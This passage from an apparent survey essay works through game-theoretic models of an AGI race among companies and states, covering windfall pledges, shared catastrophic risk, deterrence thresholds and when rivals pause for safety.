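Sharing also depends on decisions that could change. Followers benefit because companies sell access to their best models, publish weights and let staff leave for competitors. A company or government that thought it was close to a decisive advantage might stop all three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this openness as evidence that no race to AGI was under way when they wrote. If they are right, the sharing so far happened while developers were not racing for dominance, and followers might benefit less in a real race.

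Suppose two rivals think that AGI will be decisive with probability q. If it is, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. Otherwise, the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. The expected gap between winning and losing is then 20 + 180q, and each rival spends a quarter of it, or 5 + 45q. Each spends 50 if they are sure that AGI will be decisive and 5 if they are sure that it won't be. Objections that make a decisive advantage unlikely therefore reduce the race a good deal, but even a 10% chance of one nearly doubles spending from 5 to 9.5, and a one-in-three chance raises it to 20.

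However, the worry that AGI will be decisive greatly raises total effort only if both rivals share it. If one is certain that AGI will be decisive and the other is certain that it won't be, the gaps they see between first and second place are 200 and 20. The formula for unequal rivals then gives efforts of about 16.5 and 1.7, for a total of 18, compared with 100 if both believed in a decisive advantage. The believer wins 91% of the time. The sceptic accepts this because it expects second place to be nearly as good as first.

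### An intermediate prize

A developer that never reaches AGI may still build something valuable on the way. This can increase effort, even though it resembles a payoff for the loser, which should reduce effort.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, and a developer that spends x against a rival that spends y reaches it with probability

p = ax / (b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance of success that the developer's technology allows, and b is the difficulty of the research (neither is the spillover in the earlier formula). Because of b, it is possible that nobody succeeds. Suppose developers care more about winning than about profit, and so spend as much as they can without expecting a loss. A developer breaks even when x + y = 100a − b. The developer with the higher 100a − b can keep spending past the point where its rival would lose money, so only the stronger developer takes part. With a = 0.4 and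 b = 10, it spends 30 and reaches AGI 30% of the time.

If the same research can also win an intermediate prize, worth 30, with probability 0.6x/(b + x + y), the developer breaks even at an effort of 48 instead of 30, and its chance of reaching AGI rises to 33%. A developer that maximised its profit would spend less in both cases, but the intermediate prize would still raise its effort from 10 to about 14.

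In the 60 and 40 case, the loser gets its 40 even if it spends nothing. The intermediate prize goes only to a developer that does the research, so it further rewards effort. A government that paid for intermediate results to steer AI research would therefore also make AGI more likely, and would need its safety rules ready sooner. A tax discourages effort. If the government takes a share t of the value of AGI and there is no intermediate prize, the developer in the example spends 40(1 − t) − 10, which falls to zero at a tax of 75%. The government could tax dangerous systems at a high rate and safe ones at a low rate, if it could tell them apart.

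### Promising to share the winnings

Companies could also narrow the gap themselves with a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI. Its effect on effort depends on who gets the money. If each of two rivals promises the loser 40 of a prize of 100, the payoffs become 60 and 40, and each spends 5. If they instead promise the 40 to causes that both value as highly as their own profits, the outcome is worth 100 to the winner and 40 to the loser, so the gap is 60 and each spends 15.

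*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack) studies how such a pledge would affect safety. It starts from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each company has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The company with the highest c − s wins, and its s is the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e.

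Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would make winning worth about s − Δ to the follower. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore prefers to lose as long as es is no greater than Δ, so the leader can win with a safety of Δ/e, or with full safety if Δ is at least e. When e is smaller, losing is closer in value to winning, so the follower is less eager to overtake and the leader can be safer.

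A pledge to donate a share τ of the prize reduces the gap between winning and losing from e to (1 − τ)e, because winner and loser value the donation equally. If e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, safety is 40%. If both companies pledge half the prize to causes they value 80% as much as their own profits, safety rises to 72%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the follower's from 0.20 to 0.47. The leader gains even though the prize is worth 10% less to it, because it is much more likely to survive to receive the prize.

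Bova and colleagues found that companies often gain by joining a pledge before they know who is ahead. With two companies, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e = 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize if they value the donation at least 60% as much as their own profits. They will pledge to causes they value less when there are more competitors, when the gap is larger or when the companies are closer in capability. Each of these conditions makes the race more dangerous, which increases the gain from a pledge.

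They also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the pledge on learning who is ahead, but their own example gives some reason for doubt. In 56% of cases the leader is ahead by at least 0.5, so it would be fully safe without the pledge and would rather keep its profits. Its withdrawal would not reduce safety. But if the companies have pledged everything to causes that they value at 60%, a leader ahead by between 0.3 and 0.5 would also be better off without the pledge. This happens in 16% of cases, and safety would fall in them.

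Renegotiation could help. With a lead of 0.4, a 29% pledge is enough for full safety and gives the leader a payoff of 0.88, compared with 0.80 if it withdrew. Bova and colleagues showed that when some pledge benefits the leader, the leader prefers the smallest one that guarantees full safety.

The pledge proposed by Bova and colleagues takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single company that refuses, or a government with no profits to donate, can prevent it. Their model also has one winner, who must keep its promise after winning. They acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If AGI did bring a decisive strategic advantage, the rivals would have the most to gain from a pledge, but nobody could enforce it.

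## When winning can destroy the winner

The pledge model of Bova and colleagues allowed for a disaster that leaves every company with nothing. A misaligned AI system could leave its developer, or everyone, far worse off than that. Let q be the probability of such a catastrophe and D the loss it causes, in the same units as the prize. How this affects the contest depends on who bears D and whether the rivals' choices change q.

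### When only the winner suffers

Suppose the catastrophe strikes whoever wins and spares the loser. An example would be a company whose AI system causes an accident and which has to pay for all the damage. Winning then brings V with probability 1 − q and −D with probability q, so the prize becomes

(1 − q)V − qD

With V = 100, r = 1 and q = 0.2, the prize is worth 80 − 0.2D, and each rival spends a quarter of that. If D is 300, the prize is worth 20 and each spends 5. If D is 400, it is worth nothing and neither competes.

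The possible loss restrains spending only if the winner bears it. Suppose each company owns assets worth 50 and bankruptcy protects its owners from any further loss. A loss of 400 then costs the owners 50, so the prize is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to them and each company spends 17.5. Other people bear the remaining 350.

### When everyone suffers whatever the rivals do

Now suppose the catastrophe harms both rivals equally, and nothing that either does changes q. A developer might believe this if it expects somebody else to build the dangerous system anyway. Its payoff is

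U₁ = (1 − q)p₁V − qD − x₁

The term qD is the same for every choice of x₁, so it does not affect the best choice. Each rival spends (1 − q)V/4 = 20, whether D is 300 or 3 million. The risk reduces effort from 25 to 20 only because a catastrophe would destroy the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar cancellation in a race to deploy AGI first.

With D = 300, each rival expects to lose 40, but a rival that dropped out and spent nothing would still face the catastrophe and would expect to lose 60.

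The loss may also be uneven. If a catastrophe costs the winner Dw and the loser Dl, the rivals compete for

(1 − q)V − q(Dw − Dl)

The first case has Dl = 0 and the second has Dw = Dl. If the winner's system would harm the loser more than the winner, say 300 against 100, the gap between winning and losing rises to 120. Each rival then spends 30, more than if there were no danger.

### When recklessness adds to the danger

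The usual worry about an AI race is that haste makes a catastrophe more likely, and Polborn's model addresses this. Each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, from x = 0 up to some maximum. Looser restraints make the technology stronger and have no direct downside. But if any player reaches a critical level, which nobody knows, everyone suffers the catastrophe. Polborn compares this to street gangs that each gain from more violence until the government cracks down on all of them.

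Let F(x) be the probability that the critical level is x or lower. The loosest player reaches the critical level first, so its choice, x_max, determines the risk. If no catastrophe happens, the ratio form decides who wins, with looseness in place of effort. Player i's payoff is

U_i = (1 − F(x_max)) p_i V_i − F(x_max) D

where V_i is what winning is worth to that player.

A player with tighter restraints than its loosest rival gets no extra safety from them, because the risk depends only on the loosest player's restraints. It can raise its chance of winning without adding to the risk by loosening its restraints until they match the rival's. In any equilibrium without randomisation, all players therefore choose the same level of restraint, even if some care much less about winning.

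Suppose all players are at a common level x and one considers loosening to y. It would gain V_i times the increase in its chance of surviving and winning, and lose D times F(y) − F(x). Only V_i differs between players, so if the player that values winning most has no reason to loosen, no other player does either. That player therefore sets the safest level that can last, and the more cautious players match it.

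Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium as well. If players have no restraints left, nobody can loosen further, and a player that tightened its restraints alone would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in this kind of game would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, but that requires each to trust the others to do so.

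### How decisiveness raises the risk

In Polborn's example, risk rises in a straight line with looseness, and the players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. Take two players with V = 100 and D = 1,000. If one of them loosens its restraints by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about r/4 percentage points. The risk F rises by 1% of its current value, and a catastrophe would cost the player D plus the 50 it can expect from the contest. Gain and loss balance when

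(1 − F) × 100 × r/4 = F × 1,050

which gives

F = 1 / (1 + 42/r)

For two players, Polborn's general formula is 1 / (1 + 4(1 + π/2)/(rπ)), where π is V/D. For π = 0.1 it reduces to the same expression.

| Decisiveness r | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Catastrophe probability in the best equilibrium | Expected payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2.3% | 26 |
| 3 | 57% | 6.7% | −20 |
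| 30 | 95% | 41.7% | −388 |

If both players fully restrained themselves, each would have an expected payoff of 50. At r = 30, they together expect to lose 775 over a prize of 100. In a contest without a catastrophe, a player that expected a loss would drop out, but here a player that drops out still bears the risk its opponent creates. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise found that once the market is large enough, firms race for AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

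The probabilities in the table are the lowest possible in equilibrium. In this example, any looser level of restraint that the players share is also stable, because loosening further adds too much risk and tightening alone achieves nothing. With r = 3, the risk could therefore be anywhere from 6.7% to its level with no restraints. If that maximum were 40%, the only equilibrium at r = 30 would have no restraints. Polborn proved that a high enough r always leads to this result, however little the players value winning.

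The formula does not include how dangerous the technology is at each level of looseness. If safety research halved the risk at every level, the players would loosen their restraints twice as far and face the same risk as before, unless they reached maximum looseness first.

Other assumptions give a less extreme result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their capability research share at 50%. Instead they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

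### When recklessness also costs money

Polborn also considers the case where x is a costly investment, so his model can be compared directly with the two earlier cases. Let V = 100, D = 300 and r = 1, and let each unit of effort by the higher spender add one percentage point to the risk.

If a rival goes one unit above the common level, it pays 1 for the effort and raises its chance of losing about 350 (its D plus its expected winnings) by one percentage point. The extra unit therefore costs it 4.5. If it goes one unit below, it saves only 1, because the other rival's effort keeps the risk unchanged. A common level is therefore stable if the last unit of effort adds between 1 and 4.5 to a rival's expected winnings, which is true of levels from 5.3 to 20.

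| Who suffers | What determines the risk | Effort of each | Catastrophe probability | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | Fixed | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| Everyone | Fixed | 20 | 20% | −40 |
| Everyone | Higher effort, best equilibrium | 5.3 | 5.3% | 26 |
| Everyone | Higher effort, worst equilibrium | 20 | 20% | −40 |

The worst equilibrium has the same effort, risk and payoff as the case where nobody can change the risk. If each rival expects the other to spend 20, each correctly concludes that restraint would be useless. The belief that somebody will build the dangerous system anyway can therefore be self-fulfilling, even though both rivals would be much better off spending 5.3 each.

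Polborn notes that when investment is costly, players that value winning much less than the others may invest less, so not everyone ends up at the same level. High decisiveness also no longer guarantees complete recklessness if the cost of further investment is large enough.

### Whose choice sets the risk

Polborn's single critical level suits the question that worried physicists in 1942, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because the answer was the same whoever set it off. Misalignment may depend more on how each developer trains its own system. In that case, a second reckless developer adds to the danger, and any developer can reduce it by restraining itself.

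Suppose that in the example without costs, each player's technology has its own independent critical level. With r = 1, each player accepts a 2.3% risk from its own system, as before, but the combined risk is now 4.6%. The looser equilibria disappear because a player that tightens its restraints now makes itself safer.

With r = 3 the players can no longer settle on a common level. If each took a 6.7% risk, both would expect to lose 85, but either could take no risk, give up on winning, and expect to lose only 67. The contest then resembles the ratio form with r above 2, for which Baye and colleagues found that no pair of fixed efforts is stable. So the figures of 6.7% and 41.7% depend on the shared critical level as well as on decisiveness.

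*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose model Bova and colleagues later adapted, assumes instead that only the winner's safety matters. A team that cuts safety can therefore cause a disaster only if it wins. Capabilities range from 0 to μ. If two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and see a rival's success as equally bad as a disaster, each chooses a safety level of μ/2. The risk of disaster is then 50% if μ = 1 and 75% if μ = 0.5, because with a smaller μ, winning depends less on skill and more on cutting corners.

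Gan adds up the risks that the laboratories create. Each bears the whole loss in a catastrophe, but its own research contributes only a third of the total risk. In his main scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75% risk, compared with 6% if a common rule set their pace. The risk would be 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed. It would be 33% if the prize still depended on speed but each laboratory gave three times as much weight to the danger it adds. Neither the prize nor the neglect of shared risk alone produces such a dangerous race. But Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted decisiveness so that the laboratories would choose that scenario's research share.

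The value of one laboratory's restraint also depends on how risks combine. In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. In Polborn's model, one player's restraint achieves nothing as long as another player stays where it is.

The models agree more about decisiveness. Halving it in Gan's model lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analysed a race between states that could cause a disaster affecting all of them, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The effect therefore has the same direction whether the least cautious developer, the winner or all developers together determine the risk, though its size differs. However, all these models assume that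 taking risks helps a developer win.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) casts doubt on Polborn's result that complete recklessness is always an equilibrium. In its model, two firms adjust their speed continuously, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold. When the danger is moderate, both racing and restraint can be equilibria, as in Polborn's example. When the danger is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a lead can reduce the danger on its own by pausing until safety or its rival catches up. In Polborn's model, a player that is level with an equally reckless rival cannot reduce the danger on its own.

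### Weighing extinction against a prize

Calculating any of these risks requires putting the end of the world on the same scale as winning. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, at first thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In Polborn's terms, winning would then be worth nothing compared with the loss. Two players who felt this way would have no reason to take any risk. If only one did, it would gain nothing by matching a rival that takes more risk, so the result that all players choose the same level depends on each of them putting some value on winning.

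Compton later accepted a small risk, and Polborn thinks most people would do the same for a good enough reward. He compares this to workers who take slightly more dangerous jobs for higher pay. If a worker accepts $10,000 for an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, economists say he values his life at $10 million, although he would not agree to die for that sum.

The comparison is more believable for small risks than for large ones. Expected utility theory requires a player to trade a given prize against the catastrophe at the same rate at every probability. A player that accepts a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point must also accept ten percentage points of risk to turn certain defeat into certain victory. A player might well accept the first trade and refuse the second, so the 6.7% result is easier to believe than the 41.7%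 one. Making D infinite does not solve the problem, because all actions with any risk would then be equally bad.

Polborn assumes for some of his results that the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from catastrophe, because almost everyone would refuse a gamble with equal chances of each. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to think otherwise. Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if they survive it, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

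On these figures the gain is 34 times the loss. If only the winner's side received it, Polborn's formula for two players with r = 3 would give a catastrophe probability of 59%. But life-extending medicine would probably reach the losing side too. It would not be part of the prize, and a catastrophe would cost both sides 1,400 years instead of 40. If the players still valued victory itself at a tenth of their original loss, and a tightly restrained system could also deliver the medicine, the best equilibrium would carry a catastrophe risk of 0.2%. A huge benefit from AI therefore makes a race more dangerous if only the winner receives it, and safer if everyone does.

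Bostrom's comparison also leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts them will put D far higher. It does not imply that developers should hurry, either. When he includes safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay grows with the initial risk, though it is usually under ten years.

### When nobody knows the probability

Compton said he would stop the bomb project if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy. In any simulation the atmosphere either ignites or does not, so the uncertainty is about whether the simulation is right. One early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the calculated energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that part of its fuel was almost inert.

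Estimates for AI differ widely too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk if the state that wins the race has not paused for safety, and no risk if it has. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, who put the chance of human extinction at around 5% but gave higher probabilities for a wider range of disasters. The surveys did not ask about the risk from a state that races, so the 15% figure is a rough guess. Gan uses 75%, with a lower case of 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

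If the rivals are equally ignorant, the average probability replaces q, just as the expected prize replaces V. Suppose only the winner suffers, D = 300, and q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Each rival spends 5, as it would if q were certain to be 0.2. If both could learn q before spending, each would spend 25 if q was 0 and nothing if it was 0.4, and its expected payoff would rise from 5 to 12.5. When everyone suffers and nobody can affect q, learning it doesn't improve their expected payoff. Each would spend 25 if q was 0 and 15 if it was 0.4, instead of 20, but would still expect to lose 40 on average.

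Disagreement about the risk is more dangerous than ignorance of it. Suppose two players in Polborn's example with r = 3 value winning equally, but one thinks every level of looseness is half as risky as the other does. The optimist loosens its restraints until it puts the risk at 6.7%. The pessimist puts it at 13.3%, but loosens its restraints to match because holding back alone would not reduce the risk. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines how much risk everyone takes, even if a more pessimistic player is right.

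In Gan's model, the explanation of the race also depends on the risk of catastrophe at full speed. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest for the prize then accounts for 44% of the difference instead of 65%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the prize and the neglect of shared risk. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no level of decisiveness in the model would make the laboratories choose the pace that Gan assumes.

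## Whether a larger catastrophe makes rivals hold back

In Polborn's model, a larger loss D made players more careful, because each could add to the risk it faced. In the contest with a fixed risk, the size of the loss did not affect their effort. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), David Tan argues that the race to deploy AGI resembles the fixed-risk contest. In his model, two states compete to deploy AGI first, and an unsafe AGI ruins both. He concludes that no loss, however large, would deter them, and that a larger loss widens the range of conditions in which they deploy even though the expected value is negative.

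Roussel et al. and several others find instead that a large enough catastrophe gives rivals a reason to hold back. Their models differ from Tan's mainly in what a player expects to happen if it waits.

### Why the loss cancels

In Tan's model, the value of AGI fluctuates over time and safety research can lower the risk. But he derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so a one-shot version is enough to show the argument. V is the value of AGI to the player that deploys it first, and the other player gets nothing. Deployment costs I. The AGI is safe with probability p, and otherwise each player loses D. If one player waits, its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of success.

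- A player that deploys expects pV − (1 − p)D − I.
- A player that waits expects −(1 − p)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the player deploys when

V > I/p

Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, however, deployment is worth its risk only when

V > (I + (1 − p)D)/p

With p = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 500, the two thresholds are 12.5 and 137.5. Suppose V is 100. A player that deploys expects to lose 30 and a player that waits expects to lose 100. Each player therefore deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also race at a negative expected value.

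In this version, the players deploy once V passes 12.5, whatever D is. Each extra unit of D raises the upper threshold by 0.25, which widens the range. Some deployments that would have been worth their risk therefore no longer are.

Tan therefore expects little from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alerts governments to the danger. If it only raised their estimate of D, they would race as before. A disaster could also make them less confident that their own AGI would be safe, but this would have only a small effect. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 20.

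He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so its expected payoff from waiting is about zero, and D stays in the calculation. The second formula then gives its threshold, with p as the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If that chance is 5% and the other numbers are unchanged, a strike is worthwhile only when V exceeds 9,700.

### When waiting lowers the risk

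The cancellation requires waiting to have no effect on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose that waiting lowers it by d. The player that waits then expects −(1 − p − d)D, and the deployment threshold becomes

V > (I + dD)/p

so D matters again. The table uses the same p and I as before.

| Loss D | Deploys when V exceeds, if d = 0 | Deploys when V exceeds, if d = 0.01 | Worth its risk when V exceeds |
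|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 137.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 2,512.5 |

One percentage point barely changes the threshold when D is 500, but raises it elevenfold when D is 10,000. If V is 100, the player holds back once D exceeds 7,000.

Tan's formula for safety research gives one reason to think that d is above zero. In it, each further month of work reduces the chance of a catastrophe by a constant proportion. If two years of research had brought that chance down to 20%, about three more weeks would bring it down to 19%. So d could easily reach 0.01 if one player's restraint made its rival feel slightly less hurried. Tan accepts something close to this when he discusses monitoring. He argues that a leader that could verify that its rival was far from AGI would stop hurrying and wait until deployment was worth its risk. A player that visibly slowed down might have the same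 effect on its rival.

The rival might also never deploy. If there is a 5% chance that it would hold back too, waiting removes 5% of a 20% risk, which is again one percentage point. Rendall and colleagues add that racing makes misalignment more likely because it leaves less time and fewer resources for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

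However, a positive d restores only part of the deterrent, because the player weights D by d while the danger it creates is 1 − p. With d = 0.01 and a very large D, it deploys at about a twentieth of the value that would justify the risk. Tan's claim that the range of harmful deployments widens with D therefore holds as long as waiting removes less than the whole risk, but his claim that D has no influence on deployment holds only if waiting removes none of it.

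### When each rival trusts only itself

A player might also think that waiting would raise the risk, because its rival is less careful. Tan calls this extra reason to deploy the "saviour premium". It makes d negative in the formula above. If the player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 79%, and D is 500, its deployment threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is more than 1,000, it would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying first.

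So the players who fear a catastrophe most may have the strongest reason to hurry, if they think they are safer than their rivals. Both players can think this at once, though at most one can be right. A warning shot would then speed up the race. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by AI company leaders. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's claim that he founded xAI to counter competitors' misaligned systems.

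Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the United States. He argued that a healthy lead over China would let America use part of that lead for safety at the critical time. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, and that the American government would in fact use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. If the government did not use the lead for safety, racing would have raised the risk without any benefit.

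### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust game, each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. An agreement to hold back breaks down in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone enforces it, but in a trust game it can last without enforcement if each side is confident enough that the other will hold back.

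In their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how the size of the catastrophe can turn one game into the other. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

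Take A = 120, B = 20 and x = 0.3. A country's expected payoffs are:

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 80 | 60 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 40 | 20 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 60 | 40 |

With c = 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 60 each, though they would get 70 each if both held back. With c = 30, neither gains by accelerating alone. The threshold is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here.

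The last two rows reproduce Tan's result. If the rival accelerates, accelerating as well is worth 20 more than the baseline, whether c is 10, 30 or a million, because the country bears c either way. The two models therefore differ only in whether the rival's acceleration is already settled. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while in his model the race is under way and each player takes its opponent's acceleration for granted. Neither model can establish whether such a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's assumption is doubtful for the rivalry between states, though it is more plausible for American companies.

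Abraham and colleagues also point out that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the shared cost, that country would do better to hold back even when its rival accelerated.

They then let the countries invest repeatedly. Each round has some chance of producing AGI, and until it arrives the countries earn a return on ordinary AI progress. If each country commits to one pace, with c = 30 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, mutual restraint lasts only if accelerating alone would earn less than about 1.1 extra per round. With a 50% chance, that threshold rises to 10. So when AGI seems distant, the ordinary profits from AI may tempt countries more than the shared danger restrains them.

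If the countries can instead respond to each other, each may threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, this threat sustains restraint as long as both earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by accelerating together. Each must be able to detect the other's acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

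### How much trust a pause needs

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler test. It responds to Hunter Ash's argument that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back could not retaliate once its rival had succeeded. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

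In the essay's model, winning with an aligned AI is worth W, and losing to one costs the same amount. If the winner's AI is misaligned, which happens with probability q, both sides lose D. If nobody builds, nothing changes. A player that builds while its rival holds back therefore expects (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, so that restraint is stable, when

q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, q has to exceed 50%, as Ash supposed. If it is 9 times as bad, q has to exceed only 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, only 1%.

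But if the rival builds, holding back is worse by (1 − q)W, and D cancels just as it does for Tan. Mutual building therefore remains an equilibrium however large D is. What D changes is how much the players have to trust each other. Let t be the probability that the rival holds back. A player does better by holding back when

t > (1 − q)W/(qD)

With W = 100, D = 900 and q = 0.2, a competitor has to be at least 44% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If D is 9,900, 4% is enough. So a larger catastrophe can make restraint much easier without removing the danger of a race.

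According to the essay, the penalty for losing does not affect where the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game, but it does affect how confident a player must be that the rival will hold back. If the penalty is 300 instead of 100, with D = 900, the player needs to be 62% confident. So Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret is a good reason to insist on verification, but it does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

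These results also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author notes that if the loser's AI could cause one too, restraint might become the only equilibrium when the risk is high. Suppose each side's AI has an independent 20% chance of causing doom, so the risk is 36% if both build. With W = 100 and D = 900, if its rival builds, a player expects −324 from building and −260 from holding back. Holding back is also better if the rival holds back, so the player holds back in either case.

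Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also call the race a trust dilemma. They assume, much as Tan does, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. From this they argue that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and the undermining of liberal democracy.

Here, unlike in Tan, racing itself creates dangers that restraint could avoid. A state that stopped racing would give its rival less reason to attack, so d would be positive. The size of this effect is unclear. Rendall and colleagues doubt that America or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over technology that many officials regard as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

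The danger to democracy could deter a state even if its rival kept racing, because the harm falls on the winner's own society. In the one-shot version of Tan's model, a 10% chance that winning would destroy a country's institutions, which it values at 500, raises its deployment threshold from 12.5 to 75. But a country that expected its rival's victory to destroy those institutions anyway would count the loss whether it won or lost, so the loss would again cancel out.

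### Pausing without giving up the prize

Roussel and colleagues give a pausing state a better prospect than these models do, because it can still win. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the other
- the winner's advantage W, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing
- the cost C of losing control of superintelligence, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win
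- uncertainty, written σ, which makes it less certain that the more capable state wins

Each state either pauses to make its system as safe as possible, which removes all risk, or races, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. Who wins depends on the gap in capability divided by σ, so this is a difference-form contest. Only the winner's choice affects the risk of catastrophe.

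If two equal states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. Whether racing is worth the risk depends on C, and their formulas give the following ranges.

| Lead of the stronger state | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, other races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
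| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four situations Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the trust game. In Subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to do so safely, while the weaker state believes its only chance is to cut corners on safety.

Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the baseline models of Tan or Abraham and colleagues. A state that pauses while an equally matched rival races still wins 18% of the time, and wins safely, so its pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%. This reduction of 0.027 is d in the earlier formula, and it is why a state will pause whatever its rival does when C is above 8.9. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, its pause would not lower the risk, and the loss would cancel out,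 as in Tan's model.

States hold back more easily when losing matters less. With W = 0.7, two equal states can sustain a pause once C exceeds 0.8 and are certain to pause once it exceeds 5.9. A larger σ has a similar effect, and with σ = 0.2 and W = 1 the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how little a lead affects who wins. The result supports the earlier finding that less decisive races are safer, but it shows little about states that doubt whether there is a prize at all.

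The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk and that somebody still wins afterwards, which makes a pause more attractive than a permanent ban would be. The first assumption matters less than one might expect. If a pausing state still ran a 5% risk, two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 could sustain a pause above C = 2.0 instead of 1.6, and would be certain to pause above 6.3 instead of 8.9.

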